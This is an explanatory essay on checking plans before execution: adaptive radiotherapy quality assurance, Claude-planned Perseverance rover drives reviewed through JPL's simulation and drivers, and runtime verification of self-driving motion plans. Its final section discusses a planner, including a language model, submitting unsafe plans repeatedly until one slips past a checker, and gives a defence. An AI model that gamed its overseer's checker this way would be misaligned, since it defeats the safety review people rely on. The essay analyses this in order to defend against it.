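In 362 sessions between February and November 2020, a hospital in Heidelberg rewrote treatment plans while patients lay on the treatment table. The manufacturer's software recalculated each dose with a separate method and found no errors. Rippke, Schrenk and colleagues (2022) built a second checker, described in *Quality assurance for on-table adaptive magnetic resonance guided radiation therapy*, which found nine plans that staff had to change. Four had the wrong safety margin around the tumour, such as 3 mm instead of 5 mm. Four were missing part of a contour that someone had accidentally deleted. One would have sent a large amount of radiation through an opening smaller than a square centimetre, which makes the delivered dose uncertain.

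Recalculation could not have revealed the contour mistakes, because both programs used the same contours without checking them. Recalculation tests whether the machine settings produce the stated dose in the patient's scan, and in these plans they did.

The second checker compared the new contours with those of the original plan. In one case the tumour outline had grown by about 20% while the outline with the safety margin had shrunk by 55%, a sign that the margin was wrong. The comparison took less than a minute but flagged many harmless changes. For example, 57 plans had gaps in a contour, but the gaps were accidental in only four. Nobody knows how many mistakes escaped both checkers.

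Human error and contouring are also the most common sources of risk that hospitals themselves identify. Balaji and colleagues collected 300 possible failures from 11 published risk analyses of adaptive treatment, and 49.6% counted as high-risk. Human and process errors accounted for 144 entries and contouring for 124, compared with 35 for poor data and 15 for changes in anatomy. Most of the high-risk failures would happen while the patient is on the table. They include outlining a critical organ badly under time pressure, loading the wrong plan after an interruption, and delivering the old plan instead of the new one.

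These are mostly expert ratings of what might go wrong, so the 49.6% is not a failure rate. Centres with little experience of adaptive treatment tended to rate more failures as high-risk. One of the analyses found that overall risk scores fell after a switch to adaptive treatment, partly because of repeated plan reviews and automated checks. Still, the list suggests that even accurate recalculation of the dose does not address many of the most likely mistakes.

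Software can also supply a wrong input. Some versions of Ethos, an adaptive treatment system made by Varian, take tissue densities from the original planning scan and stretch them to fit the day's image. This produces a synthetic scan, which the planner uses to calculate the dose. Hoffmans, Nelissen and colleagues tested this in Amsterdam with a 3D-printed chest that held radiation-sensitive film (*Quality assurance of online adaptive radiotherapy workflows using film dosimetry*, 2026). For three tests, they deliberately used planning scans from other patients with very different anatomy. The calculated dose was wrong by up to 7% of the prescribed dose, but the independent recalculation passed every plan because it used the same synthetic scan. Such a severe mismatch should be rare, and the film agreed well with the calculation in most of the other tests.

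Shared errors limit what a hospital can gain by adding more checks. Suppose every check misses 10% of bad plans because it makes the same error as the planner, and each check independently misses 20% of the other bad plans. Two checks then let through 10% + 0.9 × 0.2² = 13.6% of bad plans, and three let through 10.7%. More checks of the same kind can never bring the rate below 10%, but a single check can if it uses different data, as Heidelberg's comparison with the original contours does.

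### Five years of checks in Maastricht

Maastro, a radiotherapy clinic in Maastricht, the Netherlands, has used several of these checks side by side. In *Evidence-based design of a patient-specific quality assurance program through retrospective analysis*, Decabooter and Nijsten (2026) examined the results for 18,558 plans from 2020 to 2024, along with 1,817 plans that the clinic also followed during treatment in 2024.

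| Check | Plans checked | Plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation before treatment | 18,558 | 239 (1.3%) |
| Log files | 14,380 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Detector measurement before treatment | 11,885 | 116 (1.0%) |
| Recalculation on scans from treatment sessions | 1,817 | 385 (21.2%) |

The second and third checks covered only plans that had passed the first, so their lower counts do not mean they are less sensitive.

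Of the 239 plans flagged by recalculation, 102 were false alarms caused by limits of the check. The other 137 had real problems, so the check's positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are genuine) was 57%. In 72 of these plans, one of the clinic's two dose-calculation methods had miscalculated the dose in bone or lung. Another 26 involved very small beams. The remaining 39 left out the supports that hold the patient still, which absorb some radiation. Maastro changed its planning rules as a result, so checking individual plans improved the planning of later ones.

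The 57% does not measure how many bad plans the check missed, because there was no independent record of which of the 18,319 accepted plans were bad. Predictive value also depends on how common bad plans are. Suppose a check detects 72% of bad plans, as in Kry's comparison, and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 5% of plans are bad, about 79% of its alarms are genuine. If 0.5% are bad, only about 27% of its alarms are genuine.

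Recalculation and log analysis also had a known limitation. Both relied on the beam measurements that the planning software used, so they would have repeated any mistake in those measurements. Decabooter and Nijsten found no such case in five years, but only the detector measurements could have revealed one. Staff recalibrated the detectors every day without correcting for changes in the machine's output, so the calibration hid any drift in that output. None of the checks on individual plans could detect this drift, so the clinic also needed regular tests of the machine.

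Most of the deviations appeared only after treatment began. Of the 1,817 plans followed during treatment, 385 (21.2%) had at least one session in which the recalculated dose differed too much from the expected one. Limits of the scans explained 92 of these. The most common real cause was the patient's position, affecting 166 plans, mostly for breast cancer. Lasting changes such as a shrinking tumour or weight loss affected another 71 plans, and temporary ones such as air in the abdomen affected 53. Three had other problems specific to the patient. Maastro checked an average of about 7.5 sessions per plan, so the share of individual sessions with a deviation was probably lower than 21.2%.

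A perfect phantom test of all 1,817 plans would have prevented none of this, because a phantom does not breathe or lose weight. Excluding false alarms, about 16% of plans had a deviation during treatment, while recalculation beforehand had found problems in only 0.7%. Adaptive treatment can correct for many changes in the patient's anatomy, so giving up the phantom test to get an up-to-date plan may be worthwhile, depending on how many new errors the rewriting introduces. In Heidelberg, 2.5% of the rewritten plans needed correction, and the second checker caught the mistakes before treatment. These percentages come from different clinics and use different definitions of a deviation, so they are only roughly comparable.

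### Testing the whole planning chain

A hospital that cannot test each adaptive plan on a phantom can still test the process that produces the plans. In an end-to-end test, staff take a phantom through every step, from the scan to the delivered dose. This tests the planner and the executor together, and the work of one test is spread over the plans that follow.

The mailed phantoms of the US audits are an early example. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 929 of 1,139 irradiations passed between 2001 and 2011, and that the pass rate rose from about 69% to 91%. Some hospitals repeated the test to improve their results, but better equipment and software may also have contributed to the rise.

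*Development of a phantom-based end-to-end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Niedling, Schindhelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test designed for Ethos in Würzburg. The team placed a 3D-printed section of a pelvis in a phantom and altered its planning scan so that the prostate appeared to have moved by 10 mm. Staff then scanned the phantom, rewrote the plan, replaced the pelvis with a detector and delivered the plan. The team set the pass thresholds using the normal variation in results across six runs without deliberate errors.

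They then introduced errors. The test detected a 3 mm shift in position, a 3% change in the amount of radiation and the wrong scanner setting. It missed a 1% change in radiation and a 3-degree error in the beam angle, but these changed the measure of tumour dose by no more than 1.2%. Several of the larger errors would also have passed under the more lenient limits that many hospitals use.

Automatic contouring did not work on the phantom, a piece of pelvis inside a plastic cylinder, because the software had learned from human anatomy. Staff drew the contours by hand, so the test left out a step that is among the greatest risks of adaptive treatment. Hospitals could test that step separately on stored scans of real patients. Time pressure is harder to reproduce. In the Amsterdam film tests, physicists did the work instead of the usual clinical staff, and no patient was waiting on the table.

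### Whether to keep measuring each plan

Physicists disagree about whether to keep the phantom test where there is still time for one. Physics World's *Redefining radiotherapy QA* reports a debate in which the speakers agreed that testing must change but disagreed about whether it is safe yet to stop routine measurement.

Unlike a calculation, measurement tests the real plan on the real machine before the patient is exposed, so it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. It also checks whether the plan reached the machine intact. Barnes cites a study of 2,774 plans in which 19.7% had at least one data-transfer failure, mostly involving manual steps. He also acknowledges studies in which measurement detected clinically important errors once physicists had set suitable tolerances. Measurement has also become easier, since many machines now have a built-in detector panel. If staff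 deliver a plan without the patient to obtain a log file, measuring the dose at the same time takes little extra work.

Barnes replies that hospitals can now test the calculation, the data transfer and the machine separately, and well enough that they do not necessarily need to measure each plan. In the Dresden study, which offers some support for this, Wolter and colleagues introduced 29 errors into a proton plan. Phantom measurements alone detected 10% of the errors, and log files alone detected 83%. Adding checks of the plan's settings raised these figures to 52% and 90%. The phantom method missed six of the 13 errors large enough to matter clinically. The log-based method missed only very small errors and cut staff time to about 50 minutes per plan.

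Measurement did poorly in Dresden largely because of where the detectors were. When the team moved them to where each error had the greatest effect, the phantom method also detected 90% of the errors, but in practice nobody knows that place in advance. Log files record every position of the proton beam, but they did not show a change in the air gap between the machine and the patient. The check of the plan's settings did.

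The comparison favours log files because all 29 errors were changes to the plan, which the machine carried out and recorded. None was a fault in the machine's sensors, which could make a wrong delivery look correct in the log. One of the researchers also works for the company that made the machine. Barnes therefore recommends log files for confirming that the machine received the right plan, but wants separate tests with its parts in motion to prove that it moved accurately. Before hospitals stop measuring, he advises them to list the failures that matter to them and show that their other checks detect each one. New techniques would still need measurement at first.

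Many hospitals have reduced measurement on weaker grounds. In 2024, 53% of Canadian centres surveyed by Tran and colleagues said they had done so. Of these, 79% gave as a reason that they had measured enough plans and found no failures. That is weak evidence if the test rarely detects a bad plan. If 300 plans are measured and none fails, the rule of three puts the share of plans that the test would flag below about 1%. If the test flags only one bad plan in 18, as in Kry's comparison, up to 18% of the plans could still be bad. With a test that detects 72% of bad plans, the limit would be about 1.4%.

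An outside audit can show whether plans pass because they are good or because the test is weak. Only a third of the Canadian centres that had cut back on measurement reported having independent audits or end-to-end tests.

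## Perseverance, December 2025: simulating an AI-written drive before sending it

At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the drivers of the Mars rover Perseverance also check a new plan almost every working day, though they have a few hours to do it. They write the rover's commands, simulate them, review them and send them. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes planned by Claude, an Anthropic language model. JPL put these plans through the simulation and review it already used for routes drawn by people.

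### A new drive every working day

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). At its top speed of 4.2 cm per second, the rover would travel 20 to 120 metres while an image came to Earth and a correction went back. Nobody can steer it live, so people have to plan each drive in advance.

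*Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) outlines the daily cycle. Scientists choose observations, engineers run simulations to see how many will fit, the team agrees on a plan, and engineers translate it into commands. JPL built its planning and simulation tools to fit this work into five hours.

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how an analyst first reviews the data from the last drive and decides whether it is safe to continue. The drivers then mark out the route by clicking on a 3D map to place waypoints. Software turns each waypoint into commands using macros, which are reusable command templates with adjustable settings. Most of the command structure stays the same from day to day, even though the route is new.

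The mission uses similar software for the rover's arm. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software had generated 233 of 300 arm sequences by October 2022. But drivers generally did not use it for recovering from faults or for other one-time activities, so these less familiar plans benefited least from reusable parts.

The main simulator, SSim, runs the rover's own flight software on an ordinary workstation, which makes it a software-in-the-loop test. It uses terrain maps, the position of the rover's joints and the current values of several hundred thousand onboard variables to predict how the rover will move and what messages its software will produce. Verma and colleagues report an average of about 60 simulations per planning day at around 20 seconds each, or 20 minutes of computing. Drivers use the simulations to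 try out changes, and SSim is deterministic, so these are not 60 independent trials of one plan. A separate program checks the commands without running them.

JPL tests the flight software much more broadly than any single drive. It feeds the software random command sequences through SSim, which has revealed tens of fatal bugs, and runs hundreds of old plans on new versions of the software. Random commands are a good defence against the kind of fault that crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers, in which a valid instruction reaches a faulty part of a tested program.

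### Two drives on the crater rim

According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, reviewed its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for an earlier Mars mission. Anthropic does not say whether Claude used the existing macros. If Claude wrote the commands from scratch, more of the plan was new than usual.

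The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. These were ordinary distances for Perseverance, which had averaged about 210 metres per driving day during a long traverse in 2022. Its record, set in June 2025, was 411.7 metres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

### What half a million variables can show

Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

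Neither account breaks the figure down, but it may largely reflect the onboard settings and state that SSim loads for every simulation, most of which would have little to do with where the rover drives. The figure does not mean that the route passed half a million separate tests.

A simulation of this kind can still catch many mistakes that a language model might make, such as a command that the flight software rejects, a setting that conflicts with the rover's current state, or a route over a mapped slope that would tilt the rover too far. Drivers also use the predictions to set limits for the real drive. If the simulated rover never tilts beyond a certain angle, they can command the real one to stop when it tilts noticeably more.

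The simulation cannot reveal terrain that is missing from its maps. Orbital maps typically have a resolution of 30 to 60 cm per pixel, so a rock 40 cm across may fill a single pixel. The rover's own cameras show much more detail, but only near places it has already been. If the planner and the simulator both rely on the same orbital map, both will be wrong about any rock missing from it. Verma and colleagues list elevation maps among SSim's inputs but no measure of how firm the ground is, so soft sand may look the same as firm ground of the same shape.

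Simulation can also miss faults that depend on timing. In March 2022 the flight software restarted mid-drive because a message arrived when the program had no response for it, and the rover lost four days of driving. A deterministic simulation on a different kind of processor is poorly suited to finding such a fault, much as repeated tests on the same rigs had missed Remote Agent's deadlock. The drivers avoided the bug by switching off the unneeded data file that triggered it, and they updated the macros so that all later plans would do the same.

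### Who caught the sand ripples

According to Anthropic, the engineers who reviewed Claude's plans made only minor changes. Anthropic describes one, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

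Human reviewers caught this problem because they had different data, as did the second checker in Heidelberg. A second expert looking only at the orbital images might have approved the original route. JPL says Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but that description is incomplete if the drivers also had ground-level images.

Giving Claude those images too might help it avoid such ripples, which would save the drivers some work. But the reviewers would no longer have information that Claude lacked, so they would depend more on their own judgement to find its mistakes.

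Nobody knows whether the original route would have caused trouble. Perseverance has crossed many small ripples with hardly any slip, but even experienced drivers can find sand hard to predict. In 2022, its drivers sent it over a ripple that it had crossed easily four months before, but it stopped 20 metres into a planned 200-metre drive because its wheels were slipping by 65.5%, above the limit of 60%. At 60% slip, wheels that turn far enough to cover a metre move the rover only 40 cm. The drivers raised the limits and got the rover across on the third attempt. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

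### An executor that chooses the path between waypoints

Perseverance has a self-driving system called AutoNav, so Claude's plan did not have to specify a way around every rock. People usually place waypoints up to about 100 metres apart, and AutoNav finds a path between them. It takes a pair of images roughly every metre, builds a height map of the ground ahead, and looks for a route that avoids large rocks and steep slopes. The rover stops if AutoNav can't find one.

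AutoNav was evidently at work during the 10 December drive, since JPL's animation shows the rover considering several possible paths as it goes. This is normal for the mission. More than 90% of the rover's journey has relied on autonomous driving, according to JPL researcher Hiro Ono in IFLScience's *NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that the rover autonomously crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed.

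AutoNav makes a coarse plan much safer because it works from fresh images taken at close range. If the plan misses a boulder that is invisible from orbit, the rover isn't necessarily in danger. The plan also doesn't need an exact starting point. In April 2022 Perseverance covered 699.9 metres over three Martian days while its drivers planned each day's driving without knowing where the previous day's had ended. They extended the chain of waypoints, and the rover kept track of which ones it had passed.

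However, NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* explains that AutoNav judges the shape of the ground but does not detect sand, so drivers have to mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. Neither the planner nor the executor could therefore be relied on to detect the ripples in December, because Claude's images did not show them clearly enough and AutoNav would not have recognised them as sand. Apart from the drivers, the main protection left was the slip limit, which stops the rover only after its wheels have begun to slip.

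Keep-out zones can also stop a safe drive. The rover's position estimate becomes less certain as it travels, so the rover enlarges each zone by that uncertainty. If a corridor between two zones is 30 metres wide and the uncertainty is 10 metres, only 10 metres remain. On one drive in 2022, the rover stopped before a gap between two craters because the enlarged zones had closed it. A new plan resets the uncertainty once people have located the rover precisely on the map.

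Researchers are trying to automate the detection of sand. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 45 km of Perseverance's driving data to train a model that predicts wheel slip from the rover's images. On held-out drives, the area under the curve was 0.874, compared with 0.816 for the best existing method. The team combined the model with AutoNav's path planner on a rover on Earth, but the model ran on a separate, more powerful computer. Its training data also contain few examples of severe slip, because drivers have kept Perseverance away from places where it was likely. A system like this could still flag suspicious ground for a person to inspect.

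Perseverance can usually just stop, an advantage that many machines lack. A car in traffic, for example, needs a more carefully prepared fallback. The rover's software checks dozens of conditions eight times a second, and at top speed the rover moves only about half a centimetre between checks.

### Two successes and no comparison

The December drives show that a language model can produce a usable rover route and that JPL's existing process can check it. But two successes in two drives only show, at the 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below about 78%, and that limit applies to Claude's plans after engineers had corrected them. JPL and Anthropic do not report how many plans Claude produced, how long the review took, or how the routes compared with ones that people would have drawn on the same days.

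It would be hard to tell from completed drives alone whether AI-planned drives have a different fault rate from earlier ones. By October 2022 Perseverance had attempted 163 drives, and 15 of them (9.2%) had ended with an unexpected fault. Up to five of these were software faults, and most of the others involved sand or uneven ground. If AI-planned drives had the same fault rate, the chance of two in a row without a fault would be 82%. At three times that rate, it would still be 52%.

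Showing that the fault rate for AI-planned drives is below 9.2% would take 32 drives without a fault. A planner exactly as good as the human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of achieving that. AutoNav also complicates the comparison because it can compensate for a poor route and make it look as successful as a good one.

JPL could learn more from shadow mode, in which Claude would plan a route every day alongside the drivers, and reviewers would record the changes each route needed without knowing who had planned it. A hundred planning days would give a hundred pairs of routes to compare, without any risk to the rover. The comparison would show whether Claude's routes contain more mistakes that experts can recognise than the drivers' routes do, and whether these are mostly about sand. It would not show how the unused routes would have worked on Mars.

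JPL introduced the rover's onboard scheduling software more gradually, testing it mostly in simulation and then giving it increasingly realistic and complex tasks on Mars. Route planning by language model seems to be at a much earlier stage. Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (August 2026) still described NASA as testing an AI tool for preparing routes.

### When planning gets faster but checking does not

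According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. How much this helps depends on how long checking takes. To use invented figures, suppose planning a route takes two hours and checking it takes an hour and a half. Suppose also that one group plans while another checks the previous plan, as might happen if JPL operated several rovers.

| | Planning | Checking | Time for one plan | Plans per 8-hour shift |
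|---|---|---|---|---|
| People plan the route | 2 h | 1.5 h | 3.5 h | 4 |
| AI halves the planning time | 1 h | 1.5 h | 2.5 h | 5.3 |
| AI halves the planning time, but checking takes longer | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 |

In the first row, planning is the bottleneck. When planning takes half as long, the planners can produce eight plans per shift, but the checkers can handle only 5.3, and an even faster AI would not increase that number. The checkers could get through all eight by spending only an hour on each, but they would have a third less time on each plan to notice something like a sand ripple.

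The last row is plausible because people do some of the checking while they plan. A driver who draws a route has already studied the ground along it, but someone who receives a finished route has to study that ground from scratch. If this adds half an hour, the number of plans per shift is back to four.

Perseverance needs only about one drive plan per planning day, so its team would mainly save time: an hour in the second row, or half an hour in the third. They could use that time to review the plan more carefully. Faster computers would not save much more, since the simulations take only about 20 minutes a day.

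Longer drives would give the checkers more work. JPL hopes that AI tools will help rovers make drives of a kilometre or more. But NASA points out that when drivers plan three Martian days at once, they have to create and evaluate three times as many segments. In the example, planning with AI would then take three hours, and checking alone would take four and a half hours of the five-hour timeline.

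The drivers already limit this work by leaving rocks and slopes to AutoNav. Where AutoNav is in control, they don't need ground-level images of every metre and can concentrate on hazards it cannot detect, such as sand. Checking time then depends more on how many of these hazards the route passes than on the route's length.

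## Automated driving: verifying each motion plan while the car moves

Perseverance's drivers have a few hours to check a plan, and the rover can stop almost anywhere. An automated car makes a new motion plan several times a second, too fast for anyone to review, and stopping in the wrong place can cause a crash. Engineers cannot test every situation beforehand either. Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there would be too many to verify even after grouping similar ones. Their group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) therefore has the car's computer verify each plan just before the car follows it.

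Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published results from this method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The car may follow a new plan only if the computer has also found and verified a fallback plan that leads to a safe state.

### Every position another road user could reach

The planner looks for a comfortable path, assuming that other road users will do the most likely thing. The checker instead uses reachability analysis, which calculates every place each road user could legally reach at each moment, given their measured position and speed. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) reports that the software looks three to six seconds ahead. To save time, it uses simplified models that give road users more freedom of movement than they really have, so the calculated regions should be too large rather than too small.

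The regions grow quickly, and a plan lasting several seconds will often run into one. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff therefore accept only the first part of a plan. Their software finds the last moment when the car could still leave the plan and reach safety, then computes a fallback from that point, either braking or swerving. The fallback must avoid all the regions and end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

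While the car drives the accepted part, the planner proposes its next plan and the check starts again. If the computer finds no new fallback, the car follows the last verified plan, including its fallback. The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. From then on, it either receives a newly verified plan with a fallback or completes the one it has, so it always has a verified way to safety. It can return to normal driving partway through a fallback, as soon as a new plan passes.

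### One cycle at 20 metres per second

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and it can then slow down by 8 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is

20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 6 + 25 = 31 metres.

A lorry is standing in the lane ahead, and the planner proposes continuing at the same speed. If the planner makes a new plan every quarter of a second, the car travels 5 metres per cycle. The checker accepts the plan only if 31 metres will still be free ahead of the car when the next cycle begins.

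| Free distance now | Free distance after one more cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 40 m | Accepted |
| 40 m | 35 m | Accepted |
| 35 m | 30 m | Rejected, so the car brakes and stops 4 m from the lorry |

The car needs less space behind a moving vehicle than behind a stationary one, because the moving vehicle also needs distance to stop. If the vehicle ahead is also doing 20 m/s and brakes equally hard, a gap of 6 metres covers the delay. If it can brake harder, at 10 m/s², it stops within 20 metres, and the gap must be at least 11 metres.

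Passengers would prefer a gentler fallback, but that makes plans harder to approve. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 56 metres and 5.3 seconds, compared with 31 metres and 2.8 seconds for harder braking. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s can cover 10.6 metres instead of 5.6, so the region the car must avoid is much larger. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and avoiding frequent rejections.

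### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 tests with a real BMW. In one, they installed a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side while a foam car stood in the lane. The BMW stopped just short of the foam car. In other tests, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that had cut in and braked hard, and around a foam pedestrian. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three tests they describe in detail. Verification takes more computing in heavy traffic, so Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose running a coarse, cautious check first and refining it if time remains.

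The car stayed safe in all 127 tests. Even if the researchers had drawn the scenarios at random, that would only put the failure rate below about 2.4%, which is far too high a limit to show that a car is safe. The case for safety comes from the proof, and the track tests add evidence that a real car can follow the fallbacks the computer produces.

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, tested the method on traffic recorded around Munich because testing it among real road users would have been too dangerous. He used three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The car remained safe even with that planner, though it braked at up to 6 m/s² on its way to an intersection. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, it averaged 6.4 m/s, compared with 6.1 m/s for an ordinary planner.

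The pedestrian in that scene was crossing illegally. The standard prediction would have excluded this, but Pek had removed the relevant rule for this pedestrian beforehand. He suggests that a separate program could decide when to remove it in normal driving, but then the car's safety would depend on that program too.

The researchers recorded a human driver in afternoon commuter traffic to find out how often the checker would intervene. For each moment, they checked whether the car could safely have continued with the driver's current steering and acceleration. On the drive with the most rejections, the checker rejected 101 of 6,157 plans (1.64%), and Pek examined each rejected plan.

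| Cause of the rejection | Number | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Failure of the software that computes fallbacks | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 54 false alarms in the 21-minute drive averaged one every 23 seconds, although they came in clusters. The longest would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice, which seems optimistic. Engineers can fix the causes of most of the false alarms, such as the missing right-of-way rules.

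Pek reports no false acceptances, but only because he counts a situation as safe if it satisfies the checker's own specification. The false acceptance rate on a real road depends on whether that specification is right.

### What the guarantee assumes

The checker can only predict road users that the car's sensors have detected. Pek's software adds imaginary vehicles at the edge of the sensors' range, in case a real one is just beyond it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same principle of always keeping a fallback to road users hidden behind obstacles. Its guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state and the calculated regions are exact or too large.

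Hidden road users also limit how useful any checker can be. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove this for two situations that look similar to the sensors but require different decisions. Suppose there may or may not be a child behind a parked van. Let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and let α be the chance that the checker lets the car drive on when the child is there. The chance that it lets the car drive on when nobody is there is then at most α + δ. With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the car has to slow down at least 89% of the time when nobody is there. No algorithm can lower that figure without raising α unless the car gets a better view of the space behind the van.

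The model of the car must also be right. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, a car with 31 metres free would hit the lorry at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Even in dry conditions a car does not follow a computed path exactly. Pek recorded position errors of up to 2.25 metres. If an error that large were entirely in the direction of travel, a car with exactly 31 metres free would reach the lorry at 6 m/s. Engineers can allow for such errors by treating every obstacle as larger than it is, but the verifier will then reject more plans.

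The assumption about lawful behaviour is the one most often false. In Pek's recordings, a quarter of the rejections occurred because the human driver kept too short a distance. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) left traffic rules out of one evaluation because many drivers in the recorded data broke them. The method guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision, as long as the other assumptions hold. If someone runs a red light and hits the car, the log may help to settle who was liable, but it does not protect the passengers. Engineers could drop more of the rules from the prediction, but the predicted regions would grow and the car would often be unable to move.

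### Plans with no safe place to stop

The method also needs a safe state within reach, which even a car does not always have. A car that stops halfway through a left turn blocks oncoming traffic, so Pek's software allowed only fallbacks that stopped the car before or beyond the intersection. In one recorded scene, the software rejected the turn for about three seconds, until a cyclist had passed and the car could cross before the oncoming traffic arrived. More generally, a car should leave one safe state only when it has a verified route to another.

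For a car, the next safe state is usually a few seconds away. Many other plans have no safe stop halfway:

- In a chemical batch, a reaction that produces heat continues after the operators stop adding ingredients. Switching everything off, including the cooling, may be the most dangerous thing they could do.
- In a financial transfer made of two linked payments, stopping after the first leaves one party without its money, and the recipient may already have spent it.
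- In surgery, the team cannot walk away from an open artery.

The fallback in these cases is another series of actions, such as emergency cooling, a reverse payment or closing the wound. It needs equipment, time and sometimes someone else's cooperation, and a checker would have to verify it from every state the plan passes through. If the next safe state is six hours away, the check also has to cover everything that could happen in that time. As with gentle braking, there may be so many possibilities that no plan passes.

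Sometimes people can redesign the task to add safe states. Chemists can add a reactive ingredient in portions small enough that the cooling can always absorb the heat from what is already in the vessel. Two parties can place their payments with a third, who releases both or returns both. These changes slow the work but shorten the period each check has to cover.

A plan can also fail without being dangerous. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most checks during driving concern immediate hazards such as collisions. A command can pass these checks and still leave the vehicle unable to reach a required checkpoint within its remaining budget.

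### Trusting the checker instead of the planner

Runtime assurance means guarding an untrusted planner with a simpler, verified program. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The TUM method works similarly, but it computes a new fallback for each plan instead of switching to a fixed safe controller.

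Companies have adopted related designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that a separate onboard layer verifies the paths its generative model produces. NVIDIA pairs an AI driving system with a second, safety-certified system for perception and planning. Neither company's description gives the rate at which its system rejects plans or accepts bad ones.

With such a design, engineers need to know whether the braking model, the sensor error limits and the predicted regions are correct, and these stay the same from plan to plan. They no longer need a simulator that reproduces everything relevant to one particular plan. The checker is a fixed program, so they can test it in the usual stages and spread that effort over every plan it will examine. Checking each plan adds a few hundredths of a second of computing. Pek notes that developers could change the planner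 at any time without certifying it, because only the safety layer would need a certificate.

Each assumption can be tested in its own way. Brake tests on wet and dry roads show whether the car can stop as fast as the model predicts. Recorded traffic shows whether real road users stay within their predicted regions, and a single drive provides thousands of such comparisons regardless of which planner was in use. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which presents a checker for an autonomous race car, recommends running the checker on the real vehicle without letting it intervene, a form of shadow mode.

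Testing alone cannot show that a checker is reliable enough. Pek cites a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the most safety-critical car components. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. Pek proposes proving mathematically that the code matches the verified method, which may be feasible because the checker has only a few thousand lines of code. His prototype had no such proof, and the 14 software failures in the Munich recordings show why one is needed. Those failures only caused unnecessary fallbacks.

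A checker also has to remain reliable when a planner submits plans repeatedly. Wan and colleagues consider a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe plans. If a planner submits unsafe plans until one passes, and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95ᵏ after k attempts, or 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen without malicious intent, since language models and search programs routinely produce many candidates.

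Their remedy is for the checker to determine the full set of permitted actions before the planner chooses one. The relevant error rate is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. A bound on that rate holds for every planner, even if the planner is replaced during the drive, provided it can't control the car any other way. However, the bounds for successive checks add up. Five checks a second make 18,000 an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance of error at each check allows up to a 1.8% chance of at least one error per hour.

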